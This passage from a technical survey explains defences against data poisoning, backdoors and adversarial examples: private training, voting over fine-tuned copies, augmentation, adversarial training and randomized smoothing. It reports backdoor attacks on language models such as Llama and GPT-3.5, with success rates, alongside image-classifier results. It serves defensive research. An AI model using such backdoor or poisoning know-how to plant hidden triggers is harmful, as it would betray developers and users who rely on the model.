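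VaultGemma achieves its purpose, since Google could not detect any memorised training text in it. But its privacy guarantee is almost worthless against backdoors. With ε = 2, the guarantee allows ten poisoned sequences to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e²⁰, or 485 million. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack would fill at least 410 sequences.

### Voting among fine-tuned models

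Fine-tuning is more promising, because a pretrained model can learn a new task from few examples. But voting on text raises other problems. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that a certificate for the tenth word holds only if the first nine stay the same, and an attacker may change those too. Models can also word the same answer in many ways, which splits the vote.

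They therefore separate two guarantees. Stability means that the attacker cannot change any token of the answer, and validity means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful answer. Validity is easier to guarantee. In the vote of 180, 40 and 30, an attacker must change the votes of 70 classifiers to tie the runner-up with the winner, but 90 to do the same for an answer that received no votes.

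In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained models to choose which software tool to call for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, on each part. The median certificate was 249 changes, almost the maximum of 250. That is more than the 50 to 90 poisoned examples that planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the task was different. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples might well be more accurate.

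Running all 500 copies in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Spreading them over many processors would restore the speed but cost more. Tuning only the last three layers of each copy made answers about six times faster, but cut accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could appear in every copy and decide the vote.

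Certificates for open-ended conversation were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and tested three models. Plain voting certified even the first token against nine changes to the data for only 10% to 46% of prompts. Yet the vote did well against an existing attack that poisoned 10% of the data, far more than any certificate covered. In the worst case, the attack success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. An attack designed to beat the vote might do better.

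### Private fine-tuning

*Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) tested clipping and noise while fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The table shows the attack success rate of a backdoor planted among 67,349 training examples.

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
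| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Waheed and colleagues relate this pattern to the group bound, since protection fades as the number of poisoned examples grows. But the bound cannot explain the actual figures. With ε = 1 and 67 examples, e^(kε) is about 10²⁹, so the bound would allow the backdoor to work every time. Clipping and noise evidently suppressed this attack far more than the bound guarantees. The attack was a standard one that did not adapt to the defence. Waheed and colleagues also cite earlier work on smaller models in which private training sometimes made poisoning worse.

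On the film reviews, private fine-tuning lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. The loss is much larger on some other tasks. When *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B with 5,000 mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 67% to 91%, depending on the privacy setting. Choosing between two labels is far easier to learn than solving a mathematics problem, and the film-review set had 13 times as many examples to average out the noise.

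## Training on altered copies of the data

Voting and differential privacy limit the effect of poisoned data but make models less accurate. Data augmentation usually improves accuracy, so most developers of image classifiers use it whether or not they expect an attack. Its main purpose is to help a model cope with ordinary variation, such as blurred or badly lit photographs, but some forms also make poisoned data less effective.

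Augmentation teaches the model which changes should not alter the answer. A cat is still a cat in a mirror image, so the training program labels both versions "cat", and the loss rises if the model gets either one wrong. In practice, the program makes a new random alteration each time it uses a photograph. The simplest alterations are flips and crops. A crop keeps only part of the picture, so the model learns to recognise a cat anywhere in the frame.

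The developer has to know which changes are harmless. A mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right", so the copy's original label is wrong. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) gives a subtler example of a colour change that makes one kind of bird look like another in a photograph.

### Mixing two images

Mixup blends two training images, and their labels, in the same proportions. For images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, the new example is

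x̃ = λ · x₁ + (1 − λ) · x₂

ỹ = λ · y₁ + (1 − λ) · y₂

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Each label is a list of probabilities, one for each class, so a blend of 60% cat and 40% dog has the label "0.6 cat, 0.4 dog". A model trained on such blends has to change its answer gradually between one image and another. This makes it harder to learn isolated exceptions, such as one photograph with a different label from everything that resembles it.

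CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label by area. Let M be a grid with a 1 for every pixel that stays and a 0 for every pixel inside the rectangle. Then

x̃ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the label follows the same formula as in mixup. The sides of the rectangle are √(1 − λ) times the sides of the image. With λ = 0.75 and an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the rectangle is 16 by 16, a quarter of the picture, so the second label gets a quarter of the weight. An older method, cutout, leaves the rectangle black and the label unchanged.

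### AugMix and its consistency loss

AugMix alters a single image in many ways at once:

1. Make three altered versions of the image, each with one to three random operations, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its number of colours.
2. Average the three versions with random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the process to get a second altered copy.

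Applying a long chain of operations to a picture can make it unrecognisable. Averaging the images produced by several short chains and blending the result with the original gives plenty of variety while keeping the subject recognisable.

The model then has to classify the original correctly and give similar predictions for all three images. If p₀ is its prediction for the original, p₁ and p₂ its predictions for the copies, and p̄ the average of the three, the loss is

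L(p₀, y) + c · ⅓ · [KL(p₀‖p̄) + KL(p₁‖p̄) + KL(p₂‖p̄)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and c sets how much agreement matters. The second term, the consistency loss, is zero only when the three predictions are identical. If the model assigns "cat" a probability of 90% for the original but only 60% for a copy, it is penalized even though it classifies both correctly.

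Each part of the method reduces errors. A network trained in the ordinary way got 26.9% of artificially damaged CIFAR-10 test images wrong. Training with random chains of operations cut this to 17.0%, averaging the chains then cut it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss cut it to 11.2%.

### The ImageNet-C test

The standard test of robustness to natural damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of damage, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images. The damage includes three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, weather effects such as snow, frost and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. Developers are supposed to exclude these 15 kinds from training, so that the test measures how well a model handles damage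 it was not trained on. Unlike adversarial perturbations, the damage does not depend on the model being tested.

Some damage is harder to see through than other damage, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, an early neural network from 2012. For one kind of damage, let E₁ to E₅ be the model's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ be AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

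Suppose a model gets 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of foggy images wrong, for a total of 250, and AlexNet's rates total 400. The model's corruption error for fog is 250/400, or 62.5%. The average over all 15 kinds of corruption is the mean corruption error (mCE). AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

An mCE of 60 therefore does not mean that the model gets 60% of the images wrong. Some papers, such as *ODF-Net* (2026), use the same name for a plain average error rate. A model can also get a better mCE by being more accurate in general. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had an mCE of 76.7, but it also made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on undamaged images (23.9% against 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much the damage raised the error rate, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

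When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced AugMix in 2019, it lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a smaller reduction in mCE, from 76.7 to 72.8, and mixup did slightly better than AugMix. Differences in training may explain part of the discrepancy, since Hendrycks and colleagues trained with AugMix for 180 passes through the data.

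Much larger models now do far better. The table combines Yang and colleagues' figures with those in *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a seven-billion-parameter image model from Meta.

| Model | mCE on ImageNet-C | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7 | Yang and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8 | Yang and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 with mixup | 71.7 | Yang and colleagues |
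| ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe | 66.5 | Yang and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-base with a modern training recipe | 53.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| DINOv2 | 24.1 | *DINOv3* |
| PEcore | 22.7 | *DINOv3* |
| DINOv3 | 19.6 | *DINOv3* |

DINOv3's score was the lowest of nine large models in that comparison. Its developers trained it without labels, partly by making its outputs agree for different crops of the same image, so altered copies were central to its training. But it is also about 300 times the size of ResNet-50 and learned from far more images, which presumably included plenty of real fog and blur. These scores therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from augmentation.

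A perfect score is probably impossible. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object completely, and the label is then no longer correct.

### Damage unlike the augmentation

Keeping the 15 kinds of damage out of training does not guarantee a fair test, because other alterations can look very similar. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on different alterations, none of them motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Networks trained with shifts and rotations did much better than one trained on clean images, while those trained with colour changes did no better. Several shifted copies of a picture laid over one another look much like motion blur.

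To measure such resemblances, the researchers averaged, over many images, how each alteration changed a trained network's internal values. They then found the distance from each kind of damage to the nearest alteration in the training mix. Across 512 combinations of alterations, a shorter distance went with fewer errors for most kinds of damage, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15.

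They then built a second test from ten kinds of damage chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for a network with ordinary training. The table gives plain error rates, not mCE.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | New damage | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
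| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian's gain almost disappeared on the new test, because the method adds random noise to part of each image and ImageNet-C contains several kinds of noise. AugMix kept more than half of its gain, probably because it uses a wider range of alterations. A broad mix is therefore the better choice in practice. Mintun and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the altered images need to resemble the damage in the test images, and that adding other alterations does little harm.

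Yang and colleagues' more recent figures fit this pattern less well. TrivialAugment, another method that applies random operations, gained less on the new damage than on ImageNet-C, but AugMix gained slightly more on the new damage and mixup gained clearly more.

Real weather is a harder test than artificial weather. Yang and colleagues' training method favours parts of the network whose output changes little when an image is damaged. It raised the score of Mask2Former, a model that outlines objects in street scenes, by 6.3 points on artificially damaged images, but lowered it by 0.2 points on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Most of the other five models they tested on both kinds of image also gained much less on the real photographs.

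### Augmentation against a backdoor

In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested whether mixing images also protects against poisoned training data. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. The first attack used a 4-by-4-pixel patch as the trigger and added it to training images of one class. The attack succeeded if the patch made the model assign images from another class to this one. One version patched every training image in the class, and the other patched a tenth of them (500 images).

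| Training | Attack success, all images patched | Clean accuracy | Attack success, a tenth patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

CutMix raised accuracy by nine points when every image carried the patch. With ordinary training, the model relied on the patch to recognise the class, so it failed on clean images of that class. Training with CutMix made it learn what the objects looked like.

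With CutMix, nearly a quarter of attack attempts still succeeded, even with only 500 patched images. Spectral signatures, where they worked against a similar trigger, cut the success rate to about 2% or less.

### Why a blended trigger is weaker

Suppose an attacker puts a bright sticker on a photograph of a stop sign and labels it "speed limit". Mixup blends this photograph, at a weight of λ = 0.7, with a clean photograph of a give-way sign. A sticker that was 100 brightness levels above its surroundings now adds only 70, and the label becomes "0.7 speed limit, 0.3 give way".

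Before blending, a model could get a very low loss by treating the sticker as proof of a speed limit. If it was 99% sure, its loss was −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. For the blended image, suppose it is still 99% sure and gives the remaining 1% to "give way". The loss is now

−0.7 · ln 0.99 − 0.3 · ln 0.01 ≈ 1.39

A model that predicted 70% and 30% would have a loss of only 0.61. Training therefore pushes the model away from certainty, and it has to use the rest of the picture to predict the other 30% correctly. The picture may be paired with a different sign next time, so the sticker appears with parts of many labels instead of always with one.

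Mixup weakens the link between the sticker and the false label but doesn't break it, because it reduces the sticker's strength and the label's weight together. A model could still learn that a sticker at 70% strength means a 70% chance of a speed limit, and that a full-strength sticker means certainty. This may be why mixup had no effect when the whole class carried the patch. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that the model could still associate the patch with the class.

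CutMix does not keep this proportion. With the same λ, the pasted rectangle covers 30% of the image, and the false label keeps 70% of its weight whether or not the rectangle covers the sticker. The sticker becomes a poor predictor of the label because the model trains on some images with the full trigger and others with none, all with the same share of the false label.

Mixup does better than CutMix in some tests. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested both methods on damaged CIFAR-10 images, mixup had an average error of 23.5%, while CutMix had 30.3%, slightly worse than ordinary training (29.0%).

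### Poison designed with the augmentation in mind

Borgnia and colleagues also tested Witches' Brew, an attack that makes hard-to-see changes to 1% of the training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image. The labels stay correct. In the adaptive version, the attacker prepared the poisoned images using models trained with the same augmentation as the victim's model.

| Training | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
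|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Clipping and noise, stronger setting | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, which is similar to the worst-case training described in the next section, but milder. It was the best defence against the adaptive attack, but it lowered accuracy by six points. The paper's title promises protection without such a trade-off, but this is true only of the methods that let most adaptive attacks succeed. Each figure is an average of only 20 runs, so small differences are weak evidence. For instance, CutMix's lower figure against the adaptive attack may be due to chance, although the researchers note that an attacker cannot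 predict where the rectangle will be placed.

Attackers have since changed their triggers. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studies training sets in which only a few images have labels and the poison is among the unlabeled ones. In this setting, ordinary augmentation easily removes small white squares and pasted fragments, so successful triggers now repeat a faint pattern across the whole image, and enough of it remains after flips and crops for the attack to work.

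Their defence against these triggers blurs the images, trains the model initially on which classes an unlabelled image does *not* belong to, and then mixes each suspect image with a trusted, labelled one. The trusted image always gets at least half the weight. In the example above, the mixing could leave the sticker with 30% of its strength and assign 70% of the label to "give way".

The full method cut the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8% without lowering clean accuracy. The first two steps alone had cut the rate from 90% to 1%, and the researchers added mixing mainly to recover the accuracy lost in those steps.

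Most other recent tests alter the input when someone uses the model, after it has learned the backdoor. *DeepSweep* (2020), an early method of this kind, altered both the infected model and its inputs and mitigated eight attacks. Newer triggers are harder to remove. In *PASTA* (2026), a trigger worked on 86.72% of CIFAR-10 images after light blurring and on 22.85% after stronger blurring. A more intense version still worked on 71.77% after the stronger blurring, but on larger images from ImageNet the same blurring cut its success to 3.91%. The trigger in *Lilith* (2026) remained effective after flips, noise, JPEG compression, resizing, partial covering and brightness changes.

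These experiments don't show whether training on such alterations would have prevented the backdoor. It might even help the attacker, because a model trained on flipped and brightened copies of a poisoned image can learn to recognise the trigger in those forms too.

Extra training images from an image generator are no safer if an attacker can tamper with them. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* that older hidden triggers worked poorly in generated images, but one designed for such images worked much better. For models that link images with text, developers can also alter the captions during fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks and Defences in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes this defence as strong against triggers based on meaning. Paraphrasing is the nearest equivalent for plain text, but it did not reliably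 stop the attack that Draganov and colleagues tested.

Borgnia and colleagues' percentages come from one small dataset and one type of network, so they may not hold elsewhere. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and reports more than 3,000 experiments with 16 of the defences. How well a defence worked varied substantially with the test setup.

Augmentation also adds code to the training process, often from an outside library. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) demonstrated three ways to plant a backdoor through that code, so a developer can start with clean data and still train a backdoored model. Developers can guard against this by inspecting the augmentation code as carefully as the data.

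## Adversarial training on worst-case inputs

In adversarial training, each time the training program uses an image, it first searches for the small change that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model to classify the changed image correctly. Ordinary augmentation alters images at random, so it rarely produces the changes that fool the model.

### Why small changes can fool a model

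The simplest image classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses one of two classes according to whether the total is above zero. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it gives the classifier 3,072 inputs, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lower all the others by the same amount. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

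3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A photograph that scored −0.5 now scores 0.46 and gets the wrong label, although no colour value has changed by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically shift the score by only √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller than the attack's shift of 0.96. A classifier that is very robust to random noise can therefore still be highly vulnerable to an attacker.

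Deep networks often behave almost linearly close to any one image, even though they are nonlinear overall. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which way to move each value to increase the loss.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed making the average *worst-case* loss small instead:

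min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, w the weights and S the set of changes the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, S usually contains every change that moves each colour value by at most 8/255. The attacker chooses a change in S to solve the inner maximisation, and the defender chooses w to solve the outer minimisation. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no change in S can make the model misclassify it.

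For a large network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in a reasonable time. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it by repeating one step:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every colour value moves up or down by α. If a value has moved more than 8/255 from the original, the projection Π then pulls it back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 from a random starting point. A value that keeps moving the same way soon reaches the limit and stays there, while others reverse when their gradient changes sign.

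Both the number of steps in the training attack and the size of the network matter. When the researchers trained with a single large step, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images this produces but had no robustness against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, probably because the boundary between classes has to be more complicated to keep a margin around every image.

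PGD finds a bad change, but not necessarily the worst one. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches found many different changes, but the losses were very similar. The researchers concluded that other attacks that follow the gradient would probably not do much better. This is good evidence but not a proof, and it doesn't cover attacks that don't follow the gradient.

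### What one training step costs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the computation in one step of typical modern adversarial training by counting forward passes, each of which runs the model once on a batch of images.

1. Run the model on the clean images (1 pass).
2. Take ten PGD steps. Each runs the model forwards and then works back to the gradient for the input (20 passes).
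3. Run the model on both the clean and the altered images, and compute the loss (2 passes).
4. Work out the gradient for the weights from both sets of images, and update the weights (4 passes).

The total is 27, compared with 3 for an ordinary training step, so adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation. The loss in the third step, known as TRADES, adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the predictions for the clean image and its altered copy. It resembles AugMix's consistency loss, except that the altered copy is the worst the program could find. A larger penalty makes the model more robust but less accurate on clean images.

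### Measuring progress with AutoAttack

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images altered by 20 steps of PGD. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% on clean images. Many later researchers reported higher robust accuracy, but they chose their own attacks, and a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is.

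Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a common test of robustness, in 2020. It runs four attacks that need no tuning for each model. Three use the model's gradients, and the fourth only queries the model. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four attacks. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight.

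*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published models using AutoAttack. The table shows some of its results for CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255.

| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2019 | Adversarial (TRADES) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Adversarial, with extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
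| 2020 | Adversarial, with extra photographs and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Adversarial, with 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Adversarial, with 50 million better generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Adversarial, with 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, still led the ranking in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Robust accuracy is lower on harder image sets. The best model reaches 42.66% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the best on ImageNet reaches 59.68%, with a perturbation limit only half as large.

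### Training on generated images

Most of the gain since 2020 has come from more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, and a large network can learn to resist attacks on those images without becoming much more robust on new ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) made more images with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. They trained the generator only on CIFAR-10, so the classifier had no outside data. In their largest runs, four fifths of each batch were generated images.

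The same type of network had reached 57.14% robust accuracy without generated images and 66.11% with 100 million from an older generator. Wang and colleagues got 70.69% with 50 million from a newer one. People can't tell the two generators' images apart, but the newer generator's images score better on a standard measure of similarity to real photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 88.74% to 93.25%. Each pass of training took no longer, because the generated images replaced repeated use of the originals.

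A generator's internal representations, as well as its images, may be useful for training classifiers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier to match those representations and reports consistent gains across several datasets.

### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether bigger models and more images would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, over 200 runs in all, and fitted a formula to the results. For perfect generated images it is

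L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E remains however large they get.

The formula showed that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it trained on. A network with 79 million parameters then beat it by about one point with the same amount of training. The group's largest run gave the 73.71% in the table.

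The longer-term prediction was that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect images. Just matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record model. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI processors.

The researchers then looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked set was 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 images to be invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some had become a blur, but in 39% of the invalid images the attack had in effect changed what the picture showed, and most of the human participants chose the same wrong label as the model. Without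 the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

So part of the missing 26 points comes from a fault in the test, which counts any change within 8/255 as harmless. The fault doesn't explain most of the gap, since people still beat the model by 17 points on the valid images. Human performance matches the predicted ceiling, which is suggestive, but only three people were tested, all from the research team, and the images were chosen to fool the model rather than people.

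### Randomized smoothing

An AutoAttack score can only overstate robustness, because a better attack might lower it. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), gives a certificate instead. It trains on noise rather than on worst-case changes, and works like this:

1. Train the network on images with random noise added to every value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
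2. To classify a new image, make many noisy copies, run the network on each and return the most common answer.
3. Use the vote to estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer.

If p is above one half, no change to the image shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

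The proof rests on how much two clouds of noise overlap. Changing the image by δ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly coincide, and the vote can't change much. In the worst case, the region that the network labels "cat" ends at a flat boundary straight across the attacker's path. When a share p of the cloud lies on the "cat" side, that boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre. After the centre moves a distance r towards it, the share still on the "cat" side is

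Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

which stays above one half until r reaches R. In the example, a change of length 0.5 could cut the share from 99% to 91% but no further. The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks far too large to analyse directly.

The length here is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, which is outside the certificate. A radius of 1.16 covers a change of about 5/255 to every value, or any change to a single value. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, the same radius allows less than one brightness level per value if the attacker changes all of them equally.

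Smoothing is also slow. A defender can only estimate p from samples, and must use a cautious estimate for the certificate to hold. If the model labels all 1,000 noisy copies "cat", the defender can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. Raising the radius to 1.9 takes 100,000 copies, all labelled "cat". More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides more of the picture, so p and clean accuracy both fall. A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

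### Lost accuracy on ordinary images

The most common complaint about adversarial training is that it makes models less accurate on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drop for 186 models listed on RobustBench. Clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, than with ordinary training of the same or a similar network. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% right. The average robust model was 12 points behind it, and the ten most robust were about 6 points behind.

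These averages include many old models, and the loss in clean accuracy has since shrunk. Bartoldson and colleagues' model is 1.1 points below the ordinary model in RobustBench's list, although the ordinary model is a smaller network trained without generated images. Another approach combines an ordinary classifier with a robust one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 example in the same list, has a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%.

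Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often someone attacks. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and suppose that the ordinary model gets all of those wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues' model makes fewer mistakes overall when

73.71 · q > 1.10 · (1 − q)

which is true once q exceeds about 1.5%. For an average CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, with a loss of 7.6 points and a robust accuracy of 53.4%, the break-even share is about 12%. Most photo-sorting software will never see attacks on that scale. A filter for banned images might, and there a single mistake that an attacker can choose may also cost more than many random ones.

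### Attacks of a different kind

A model trained against one kind of change may be no better against another. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary model correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models got between 22.0% and 38.8% right. One explanation is that adversarial training makes a model rely on broad areas of light and dark, which fog washes out. But adversarial training does help on average across all kinds of natural damage.

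Developers can train against several kinds of attack together, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) does. They may not need to include every kind. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes earlier work by Croce and Hein, who fine-tuned a model against attacks limited by two measures of size: the largest change to any one value, and the sum of all the changes. Robustness under both also gave robustness under the measures in between, including straight-line distance. The 2025 paper's own method updates a model as new attacks appear after it is in use. These methods do not help much against attacks such as a sticker on a road sign.

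Robust models may also help attackers. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that examples made to fool one model also fool others. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples made on adversarially trained models were especially effective against other adversarially trained models. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 results show the same pattern. Their adversarially trained model got 86.0% right when the attack came from a copy with ordinary training, but only 64.2% when it came from a separately trained robust copy. A direct attack was more effective still, cutting accuracy to 45.8%, but an attacker without access to a company's model can download a robust one and practise on that.

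### Defences that only hid the gradient

Some defences seemed to work as well as adversarial training with far less computation, but they only made the gradient less useful to attackers. Athalye and colleagues got around seven such defences in 2018. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value in an image to one of a few levels before passing it to the network. A tiny change to the input now usually makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can still find the network's mistakes by estimating the gradient another way or using a method that doesn't need it. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences in that study that did not rely on disrupting the gradient.

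A reader can often spot the problem in a paper's figures. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it, so a defence that holds up better against white-box attacks than black-box ones probably has a spoiled gradient. Mądry and colleagues' model passes this test, with 45.8% accuracy under white-box attack and 64.2% under black-box attack. Accuracy should also collapse if the attacker can make large enough changes to the image. They point out that an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy when each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.7, although any limit above 0.5 lets an attacker turn the picture a uniform grey.

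For the same reason, Croce and colleagues normally admit only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run their own search on each input. They say that defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they come with a proof, as randomized smoothing does.

Even these rules don't catch everything, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. This probably explains why sources disagree about MeanSparse, a method that modifies a finished robust model to damp small variations in its internal values. Bunzel gives one MeanSparse model a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which would rank it first. Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10%, slightly below Bartoldson and colleagues' unmodified model.

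### Turning the idea against poisoned data

Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to poisoning in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021). During training, their method creates poisoned examples aimed at the current model and adds them to the batch, so that the model learns not to respond to them. They reported that this worked against backdoors and attacks on single chosen images, withstood adaptive attacks, and reduced accuracy less than clipping gradients and adding noise did. Like other adversarial training, it prepares the model for the kinds of attack that the developer thought to include.

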